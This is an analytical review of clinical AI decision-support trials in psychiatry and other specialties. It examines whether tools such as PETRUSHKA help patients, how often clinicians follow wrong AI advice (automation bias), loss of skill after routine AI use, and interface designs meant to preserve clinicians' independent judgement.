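The screen shows the three best-scoring options, with dots for the strength of each recommendation and the predicted risks of five side effects. It reveals a drug's name only when someone selects that option. This could weaken the influence of habit, because a doctor who usually prescribes sertraline sees the predicted effects before the drug's name. The clinician and patient make the final choice together.

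The tool cannot correct a wrong diagnosis. The trial admitted only patients whose depression was neither bipolar nor psychotic, so the 34-year-old man should not have been eligible. But none of the tool's listed predictors concerns mania. If his psychiatrist had missed what happened last spring, PETRUSHKA would have ranked antidepressants for him as for anyone else.

### Fewer patients stopped treatment

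Cipriani and colleagues randomly assigned 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care, in which clinicians relied on their own judgement or guidelines. The main outcome was whether the patient stopped the prescribed antidepressant for any reason within eight weeks.

| | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped within 8 weeks, any reason | 41 of 241 (17.0%) | 69 of 252 (27.4%) |
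| Stopped within 8 weeks because of side effects | 22 of 241 (9.1%) | 39 of 252 (15.5%) |
| Mean PHQ-9 depression score at 24 weeks (0–27) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Mean GAD-7 anxiety score at 24 weeks (0–21) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

At eight weeks, about one more patient in every ten was still taking the drug in the group that used the tool than in the comparison group. The adjusted relative risk of stopping was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Side effects accounted for about 60% of the gap between the groups, as one would expect from a tool that asks patients which side effects they want to avoid.

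The main analysis left out 47 of the 540 patients, 30 from the PETRUSHKA group and 17 from usual care. Twenty of the 47 turned out to be ineligible. If all 47 had stopped their drug, the discontinuation rates would have been 26% with PETRUSHKA and 32% with usual care, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. But that assumption is severe, and if the 47 had stopped at the usual-care rate of 27%, the tool would still have had a clear advantage.

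A more serious problem is that patients knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug. A patient who has listed the side effects she fears, and believes her drug was chosen to avoid them, may put up with a dry mouth for longer. Persisting might help her, but it would not show that the tool had picked the right drug.

### Self-reported symptoms and blinded ratings

The evidence that the tool improves symptoms is weaker. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports no significant difference in self-reported depression or anxiety at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group's PHQ-9 score was 1.92 points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.06). But psychiatric assessors who did not know which group patients were in found no significant difference in symptoms at either time.

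Patients who knew their treatment was tailored may have described their symptoms more favourably. The assessors' ratings may also have missed a small benefit, since a non-significant result does not prove that two groups are the same.

Missing data add to the uncertainty, since only 258 of the 540 patients (48%), 129 in each group, had a PHQ-9 score at 24 weeks. Different kinds of patients may have been missing from each group, even though the same number had scores. If the missing PETRUSHKA patients were, on average, just under two points worse off than the missing usual-care patients, the tool's advantage would disappear.

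Longer treatment alone is unlikely to explain the lower PHQ-9 scores. At eight weeks, the share of patients still taking their drug was only about 10 percentage points higher in the PETRUSHKA group. Staying on treatment would have had to improve those extra patients' scores by more than 18 points each to account for the whole 1.92-point difference, but the average score at the start was 16.6. The gap in continuation may have widened after eight weeks. If it didn't, much of the difference must come from better-suited drugs, biased self-reports, missing data or chance.

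The University of Oxford says the findings provide "strong evidence" for digital decision-support tools, and its announcement does not mention the blinded ratings. But according to the paper's abstract, the lack of a double-blind design and the missing data "limit the validity of these results". The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence that the software helps patients stay on treatment than that it helps them recover.

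### How often prescribers followed the tool

Neither the abstract nor the university's announcement reports how often prescribers chose one of the three proposed drugs, or why they chose something else. The researchers recorded the final treatment decision, so they should be able to calculate how often prescribers chose a proposed drug.

The tool had a large influence on which drugs patients received. According to Psychiatric News Alert, 81% of the PETRUSHKA group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. In usual care, 76% received sertraline, citalopram or fluoxetine, so at most 24% received one of the first three drugs. Randomisation should have made the groups similar, so the tool must have changed the drug for at least about 57% of patients, allowing for some sampling error.

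This effect is much larger than in the vignette experiment on antidepressants, where correct recommendations barely changed clinicians' choices. PETRUSHKA offered three options instead of one, hid their names at first and involved the patient in the decision. Any of these features could have made doctors more likely to accept its advice, as could their willingness to join a trial of the tool.

At least 57% of prescriptions changed, but that figure doesn't measure how often prescribers followed the list. If they chose a proposed drug for 95% of patients, the 17% discontinuation rate mostly reflects the tool's recommendations. If they did so for 70%, the rate also reflects many overrides, and the overall result can't be used to determine whether those overrides helped or harmed patients.

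The trial cannot classify individual decisions as over-reliance or under-reliance, because it is impossible to know how the same patient would have fared on another drug. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the tool's list with those whose doctors departed from it would not solve this problem. A doctor might override the tool because a patient had already reacted badly to two of its suggestions, and such a patient might be more likely to stop taking any drug. The trial measures the combined effect of the recommendations, the clinicians' responses to them and the conversation with the patient.

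The conversation alone may have produced some of the benefit. Cipriani told ConsultantLive that identifying which part of the intervention helped would require a much larger sample and a different design, such as a factorial trial, which tests the parts of a treatment separately and in combination. His team plans to use a double-blind design in its next study.

Another possibility is that the tool simply moved patients from sertraline to drugs that most people tolerate better. Four in five patients in the PETRUSHKA group received one of three antidepressants. If these suited most people better than the usual choices, a fixed list of three could have worked as well as individual predictions. A trial could test this by having both groups discuss side effects, then giving one group PETRUSHKA's recommendations and the other a fixed list.

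These uncertainties affect how far a clinician should defer to the tool. Even Cipriani, speaking to HCPLive (2026), warned against trusting any such tool automatically, because its predictions may not hold for patients not represented in the data used to build it.

### Why the tool helped less in Canada

PETRUSHKA was less effective in Canada, where the setting was psychiatric, than in Brazil and the UK, where Psychiatric News Alert says the setting was primary care. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists know a wider range of antidepressants and may already tailor treatment better. If so, Canadian patients in usual care should have stopped treatment less often than patients in the other two countries, and their psychiatrists should have prescribed a more varied set of drugs. Both predictions could be checked against the results for each country.

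Under-reliance would also produce this weak result. Psychiatrists who trusted their own experience may have rejected suggestions that would have helped their patients. In that case, they would have prescribed much the same drugs with the tool as without it, and departed from its list more often than primary care doctors did. However, frequent overrides would also fit the researchers' explanation if the psychiatrists' own choices were as good as the tool's suggestions.

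The difference may also be due to the patients. Psychiatric clinics tend to see people who are harder to treat, while PETRUSHKA is meant for a first or second treatment with a single antidepressant. Ostinelli and colleagues planned only one Canadian site, the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, so that site's result could reflect local practice or chance.

The trial's method of randomisation could also have reduced the effect. HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* notes that the researchers randomised individual patients rather than groups. A doctor could therefore treat patients in both arms of the trial and, after using the tool, start asking usual-care patients about side effects as well. This would make usual care more like treatment with the tool, especially at a site where a few psychiatrists treated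 most of the patients.

A small vignette experiment gives some reason to take under-reliance among psychiatrists seriously. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care doctors chose antidepressants for three invented patients, saw simulated AI predictions and chose again. Each doctor saw the predictions in three formats, one per patient:

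| How the system presented its predictions | First choice changed | Psychiatrists who said they changed | Primary care doctors who said they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 26.3% | 38.5% | 77.8% |
| Ranking with weights fixed by experts | 15.8% | 23.1% | 55.6% |
| Ranking with weights the doctor could adjust | 33.3% | 53.8% | 66.7% |

Psychiatrists reported changing their minds less often than primary care doctors in every format, and least often when experts had fixed the weight given to each outcome. One participant objected that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". PETRUSHKA also fixes the balance between efficacy, discontinuation and side effects, so some psychiatrists may have resisted it for the same reason.

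The percentages in the first column imply only 14 changes among 56 recorded first choices, too few to show which format influences doctors most. Doctors said they had changed their choice in 33 of the 66 cases, but they could have done so in at most 24, counting all ten cases without a recorded first choice. Since no choice counted as correct, the experiment cannot show whether the psychiatrists were wrong to keep their own.

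### Aifred's trial with specialists

A trial of another system suggests that psychiatric specialists may also benefit from decision support, though the evidence is fragile. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested software from the Canadian company Aifred Health. The software predicts a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two drug combinations. A separate part applies treatment guidelines and, at later visits, gives the clinician advice based on the patient's progress.

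The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients. One group used the software, while the other received guideline training and their patients' questionnaire results. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew which group the patient's clinician was in. PETRUSHKA's self-reported scores lacked this safeguard. Trained raters used a depression scale to assess symptoms, and a score below 11 counted as remission.

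Twelve of 42 patients (29%) whose clinicians had the software were in remission at the end, compared with none of 19 in the control group (p = 0.01). The researchers had aimed for 350 patients but ran out of money. They acknowledge that about 10% of such a control group would normally be in remission, which would mean about two patients. If two control patients had been in remission, the p-value would have been about 0.19.

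Clinicians with the software also recruited more patients than those without it (53 versus 21). They knew which group they were in before they recruited anyone, so they may have chosen different patients or been more motivated to treat them well. Many of the researchers worked for Aifred Health or owned shares in it.

Benrimoh and colleagues recorded whether clinicians opened each part of the software, which shows how much they used the AI:

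| Visit | Opened the guideline advice | Opened the AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4–6 | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 47% | 0% |

The designers intended the AI predictions only for the first treatment decision, so the sharp drop in their use is not a sign of growing distrust. Clinicians kept consulting the guideline advice for most of the trial, so it may have contributed more to any benefit than the AI did. Of the 16 clinicians in the software group who recruited patients, three never opened the AI predictions.

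The 2024 preprint *Artificial Intelligence in Depression* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues) states that clinicians chose treatments consistent with the AI about as often as in an earlier simulation study, but its main text gives no percentage. Even a high percentage would be hard to interpret, because the AI usually ranked escitalopram first, the researchers had told clinicians so during training, and some psychiatrists might have prescribed it without the AI.

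## Wrong AI advice in other branches of medicine

The prescribing trials could not show how often clinicians followed bad advice. Researchers in other branches of medicine can take a mammogram or a written case with a firm diagnosis, attach a wrong suggestion and count the doctors who follow it. Their experiments are the best evidence that wrong advice misleads trained clinicians, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison the researchers chose.

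### Trained doctors and an optional chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants were registered doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for a case, use conventional resources, or rely on their own judgement.

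Half the doctors got ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, using the scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Participants named three possible diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one. Findings for and against each diagnosis, and up to three next steps, earned one point if partly correct and two if completely correct. The participant's top diagnosis earned one point if it was reasonable and two if it was the best answer.

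| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the unadjusted fall in correct top diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 points, twice the difference in the table. If the errors also affected only the 70% of doctors who consulted ChatGPT, the fall among those doctors was about 41 points.

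But the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap includes both the harm of wrong advice and the missing benefit of correct advice. Suppose doctors without AI would have named the right diagnosis in 75% of these cases. Correct advice would then have raised their accuracy to 90.5%, and wrong advice would have lowered it to about 62%. Roughly half of the 29-point gap would exist because the group given wrong advice didn't get the benefit of correct advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but measuring that bias's share would require a third group working without ChatGPT. The break-even formula also needs clinicians' unaided accuracy, so this trial can't show how accurate ChatGPT would have to be before doctors did better with it than without it.

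The trial also provides little evidence about the value of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that every participant had taken the course. These doctors were still influenced by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but untrained doctors might have done worse. A later trial, covered in the next section, tested whether a behavioural nudge could help doctors with similar training.

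### Radiologists and a fictitious AI

In the best-known earlier experiment, described by Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

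| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. If the AI had never been wrong, beginners using it might have seemed to read mammograms as well as experts. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the experts chose the right category less than half the time.

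As in the Pakistani trial, the higher figures come from readings with correct advice, so some of the drop may come from losing that help. The error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez notes, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Under the formula for assisted accuracy, inexperienced radiologists would be right in about 62% of cases and very experienced ones in 71% if 30% of suggestions were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists responded to correct and wrong suggestions as before, the figures would be 77% and 80%.

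However, the radiologists might become complacent with so few errors. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often that would happen with a real product.

The errors in both experiments were mainly wrong answers that doctors could accept. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of cases where the AI fails to mark something. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This comparison includes an unaided baseline, so the loss of the AI's help can't explain the drop. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is a warning about omission errors. A psychiatric summary that leaves out a period of mania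 would be a similar omission.

### How much experience protects

A larger study of eardrum images found that experience gave less protection. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 images of children's eardrums as normal or as showing one of two ear conditions. They then saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the images.

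| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 64% | 75% |
| 18 images where the AI was right | 67% | 83% |
| 3 images where the AI was wrong | 41% | 25% |

The AI raised overall accuracy because it was right for six of every seven images. On the three images with wrong advice, medical students' accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, from 35% to 17%. Among doctors with at least 11 years' experience, it fell by 20 points, from 56% to 36%. The experienced doctors were still more accurate than the students, mainly because they started out more accurate.

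Hedman and colleagues recorded a first answer, so they could also count how often participants changed their minds. Participants saw wrong advice after giving the right answer 322 times, and they gave up their answer 174 of those times (54%). The published ratios imply a rate of about 47% for the most experienced doctors and 55% for those with five years' experience or less. These figures suggest that experience offered modest protection, much less than it did among the radiologists.

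Under-reliance was about as common. In 1,530 cases, participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, and they still ended with a wrong answer in 746 of them (49%). That figure is less certain, because the published counts imply an accuracy of 78% with correct advice, not the 83% the paper reports. Every participant also viewed the images first without AI and then immediately again with it, so a second look may explain some of the changed answers.

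The 174 abandoned answers make up 54% of the cases in which this error was possible, but only 3% of all 5,439 assessments. Studies that report the error as a share of all assessments can make over-reliance look rare. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of consultations the experts abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates depend on how often the AI is wrong and the expert right, as well as on how readily the expert gives way, so they can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results.

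In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* similarly reports that people with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled when an AI explained a wrong answer.

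Together, these studies are much stronger evidence than the four trainee decisions in the ADIS experiment that less experienced clinicians are at greater risk. But they don't justify exempting senior clinicians from safeguards. Less experienced clinicians may also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a study of several readers in which the most junior benefited most, though the paper's own results include a 42.6-point improvement among emergency medicine specialists in subtle cases.

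### A diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied AI advice given during a conversation with the patient, which written cases and single images leave out. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. The cases came from a pool of 40 that the researchers chose for their difficulty. In 140 consultations, assigned at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see.

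Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, their list included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% CI 2.7 to 22.6). The correct diagnosis came first on the list in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer on average.

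Because the assistant also ran in the background, the researchers could compare how often doctors' first diagnoses matched its suggestions when they could see them and when they could not:

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Suggestion hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Showing doctors the assistant's suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong, so right suggestions seem to have influenced them little more than wrong ones. Doctors gained overall because the assistant was right in 62% of consultations. After adjustment, the increase for wrong suggestions was still 17 points but was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the result is consistent with either no over-reliance or a large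 amount of it.

The benefit in an ordinary clinic may be smaller, because the doctors could not use reference books or websites in either condition. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

An exploratory analysis found that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. Chance could have produced some of this pattern, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case's difficulty by how often doctors had missed it without help, using about three consultations per case. A case that three doctors happened to miss would count as hard, and the next doctors would probably do better on it with or without AI. Similarly, they would probably do worse on a case that all three happened to get right. The researchers therefore treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test, and it does not establish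 that doctors should turn the AI off for simple problems.

In a trial with written cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no clear benefit from giving doctors GPT-4 in addition to conventional resources. Sánchez gives the median scores of the 50 doctors as 76% for the group with GPT-4 and 74% for the group without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The result is an example of under-reliance only if doctors saw good answers and rejected them, not if their prompts never produced those answers.

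### Agreement in 102,059 virtual visits

Data from ordinary care cover many more cases but are harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of diagnoses. Clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and a diagnosis from anywhere on its list in 84.2%.

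These figures do not support the conclusion that clinicians copy the AI, or that the AI is accurate. In the Spanish simulation, doctors' first diagnoses matched the AI's in 66 of 120 consultations (55%) when they could not see its suggestions, so none of that agreement was due to reliance. When the suggestions were visible, agreement rose to 102 of 140 (73%).

Different amounts of AI influence could produce the 60.9% figure. If clinicians were right in 80% of visits, the AI's top diagnosis was right in 76%, and their errors were independent, both would name the correct diagnosis in about 61% of visits without any influence. But clinicians who would have agreed with the AI in only 45% of visits could reach the same total by switching to its answer in 29% of the remaining visits. Only the second group could show automation bias, and how much would depend on how often the answers they adopted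 were wrong.

The figures don't establish the AI's accuracy either, because the study compared the AI's diagnoses with the clinician's final choice. If a clinician accepted a wrong diagnosis, the visit counted as a success for the AI. Ba Srada and colleagues therefore call the result concordance instead of accuracy. Clinicians chose something other than the top diagnosis in 39% of visits, so they did not accept it automatically, but nobody knows how many of those choices were correct. Hiding the list in a random sample of visits, as in the simulation, would show how much it changes clinicians' choices. Judging whether the changes were improvements would also require a diagnosis from someone who had not seen the list.

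### Weaker bias in realistic work

People with little at stake may accept AI advice more readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Automation bias was much weaker in the studies where experts did realistic tasks, which included all four that found none.

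The survey's counts are slightly inconsistent, since its three groups of studies with automation bias add up to ten, not nine. Counting positive and negative studies also ignores their size, so a small study that missed a real effect would count as evidence against it. The survey's explanation is also incomplete, because the radiologists and primary care doctors described above were misled even on familiar kinds of diagnosis. Even realistic experimental tasks may lack the consequences that make clinicians careful in practice.

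The strongest evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with 105,934 participants. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI missed them, that rate should have risen. The AI may still have misled some radiologists, but not enough to prevent an overall increase in cancer detection.

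Wrong automated advice has also caused harm in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners. The clinicians rejected wrong advice more often than the radiologists rejected fictitious advice, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

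### Loss of skill after routine use

All these experiments measured decisions made with AI available. Clinicians who come to depend on AI might also perform worse without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. In it, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy.

Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

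Sánchez regards the result as an early warning, not proof. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment missed, and detection may have been falling for unrelated reasons. Centres that had not introduced AI could have served as a comparison over the same six months. The study also can't distinguish a loss of ability from a change in attention. A doctor used to seeing suspicious spots marked on a screen may look less carefully without the marks, and might recover quickly once she notices. Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts.

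Even if the effect is real, patients may not have been worse off overall. In a separate trial that Sánchez reviews, detection was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it, a larger difference than the fall in Poland. The loss would matter most when the software failed or wasn't available.

History-taking is probably the psychiatric skill most exposed to AI interviewers and scribes. Trainee psychiatrists might never fully develop it, unlike the Polish doctors, who had learned their skill before the AI arrived. If software such as the KAIST interviewer takes most first histories, trainees may get less practice at asking a patient with depression about mania. No comparable measurements exist to show whether this happens.

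### What might differ in psychiatry

Van Zyl warns psychologists about automation bias and cites a trial of doctors and a language model as a clear demonstration of it. It is reasonable to expect the same kind of error in mental health care, but not necessarily of the same size. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians scored only 8.5 points lower on a 100-point scale with incorrect advice than with correct advice. The corresponding gap in the Pakistan trial was about 29 points for the top diagnosis. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the antidepressant prescribers clearly made little use of correct advice, and they already scored low without any advice, so incorrect advice had less room to lower their scores.

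Psychiatrists also have no image to recheck. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy partly because a doctor can quickly inspect the spot it has marked, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If he is right, wrong advice should be harder to catch in a psychiatric report than on a scan. However, the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could see the mammogram and still followed wrong suggestions, so being able to check an image does not always stop doctors from following wrong advice. A psychiatrist can ask the patient another question, but may see no need to if the report is convincing.

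In other specialties, a clinician who doubts an AI's advice can often order a test. Ba Srada and colleagues describe an experiment in which 121 telehealth providers assessed sore throats. With some AI displays, providers trusted the advice less than a familiar clinical score and requested more confirmatory tests for negative cases. The average testing rate was 0.45 or 0.51 with AI, depending on the explanation, and 0.30 with the familiar score. Some of those tests may have been unnecessary, but they could settle providers' doubts. A psychiatrist who doubts an AI's diagnosis has to rely on further interviews, records, relatives or a colleague's opinion.

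Doctors often disagree about psychiatric diagnoses, so a wrong suggestion can easily look reasonable. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they must make predictions from incomplete information, as psychiatrists do when they choose an antidepressant. But to measure over-reliance, researchers need suggestions that every expert would agree are wrong, and clinicians should find these easier to spot than a plausible misdiagnosis. Experiments with planted errors could therefore underestimate how often psychiatrists accept mistakes in real reports.

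Feedback is also slower in psychiatry. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy that a suggestion was wrong, but years may pass before a patient has the manic episode that tells a psychiatrist the depression was bipolar. Even in hospital medicine, where outcomes appear within days, clinicians can miss a model's poor performance. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to notice. A psychiatric service would have even more trouble detecting such a pattern, or a decline in its clinicians' skill, because it has no routine count of missed diagnoses comparable to the adenoma detection rate.

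## Ways to keep clinicians' judgement independent

Psychiatrists may learn years later, or never, that an AI report was wrong, so a safeguard has to work while they are still deciding. Designers can change when the AI's answer appears, how certain it looks and how easily a clinician can check it. Most tests of these measures come from outside psychiatry. In these tests, measures that help clinicians resist wrong advice often make them resist correct advice too.

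### A traffic light beside the recommendation

In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. As in the group's earlier trial in Pakistan, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

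The control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw two cues whenever they opened a recommendation. The first, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second, next to the recommendation, was a numerical rating with a coloured light.

According to the trial's registration, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) were each to rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

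Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is encouraging, but the abstract gives only one figure for all six cases, which does not show whether the nudge made doctors rely too little on correct advice. The nudge could have had no effect on the three cases with correct advice and raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. It could also have lowered scores on the cases with correct advice by 5 points and raised the others by about 20. These two patterns would have very different consequences in a clinic where most advice is correct.

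The colour rules could plausibly cause some under-reliance. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models rate a recommendation at 80%, 85% and 85%. The average is just over 83%, so the light turns red, although the recommendation is probably right. A correct recommendation gets a green light only if all three models rate it at 100%.

It is also unclear whether the nudge made doctors think more independently. The general accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could make doctors more cautious but could not help them identify which recommendations to doubt. The light could help with this because it gave them a second machine opinion on each case, but doctors may have followed it instead of checking the recommendation themselves. Testing this would require cases in which the light was green and the recommendation was wrong.

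Such cases may be more common in practice than in the trial. Other language models can probably spot an error a researcher inserted into a sound recommendation more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three models read the same incomplete summary of the 34-year-old man, they might all be confident that he has depression.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is one of several cognitive forcing designs, which interrupt quick acceptance and prompt people to think. A clinician who has already weighed the evidence can compare her judgement with the AI's and may notice a conflict she would otherwise have missed.

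Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did, and they helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people also followed the AI less when it was right, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

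A later experiment with trainee teachers had a more favourable result. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that making a plan before seeing the AI's advice helped mainly when the advice was wrong. Trainees who had already made a plan were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation or its reasoning.

The most detailed evidence from clinicians comes from a study of dog X-rays. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output and could then revise their answer.

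| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists were expected to agree, since the reference standard was most reliable there. Deciding first appears to have helped when the AI was wrong and done a little harm when it was right. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If deciding first gains *g* points of accuracy where the AI is wrong and loses *l* points where it is right, it raises overall accuracy only when the AI's accuracy *p* satisfies

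p < g / (g + l)

With a gain of 4 points and a loss of 2, the limit is 67%. The AI in the study was right on 94% of all findings, so showing its output immediately would be better by about 1.6 points. These differences are small compared with their margins of error, so the limit is only a rough guide. Like the break-even formula, it also counts every mistake equally.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Clinicians in the laryngology study by Hou and colleagues also answered first, but they adopted the AI's category far more often when they disagreed with it. Answering first therefore does not always stop clinicians from changing their answer. Part of the difference may be because the laryngology card gave the AI's reasoning, while the veterinary display gave only a confidence score and a flag.

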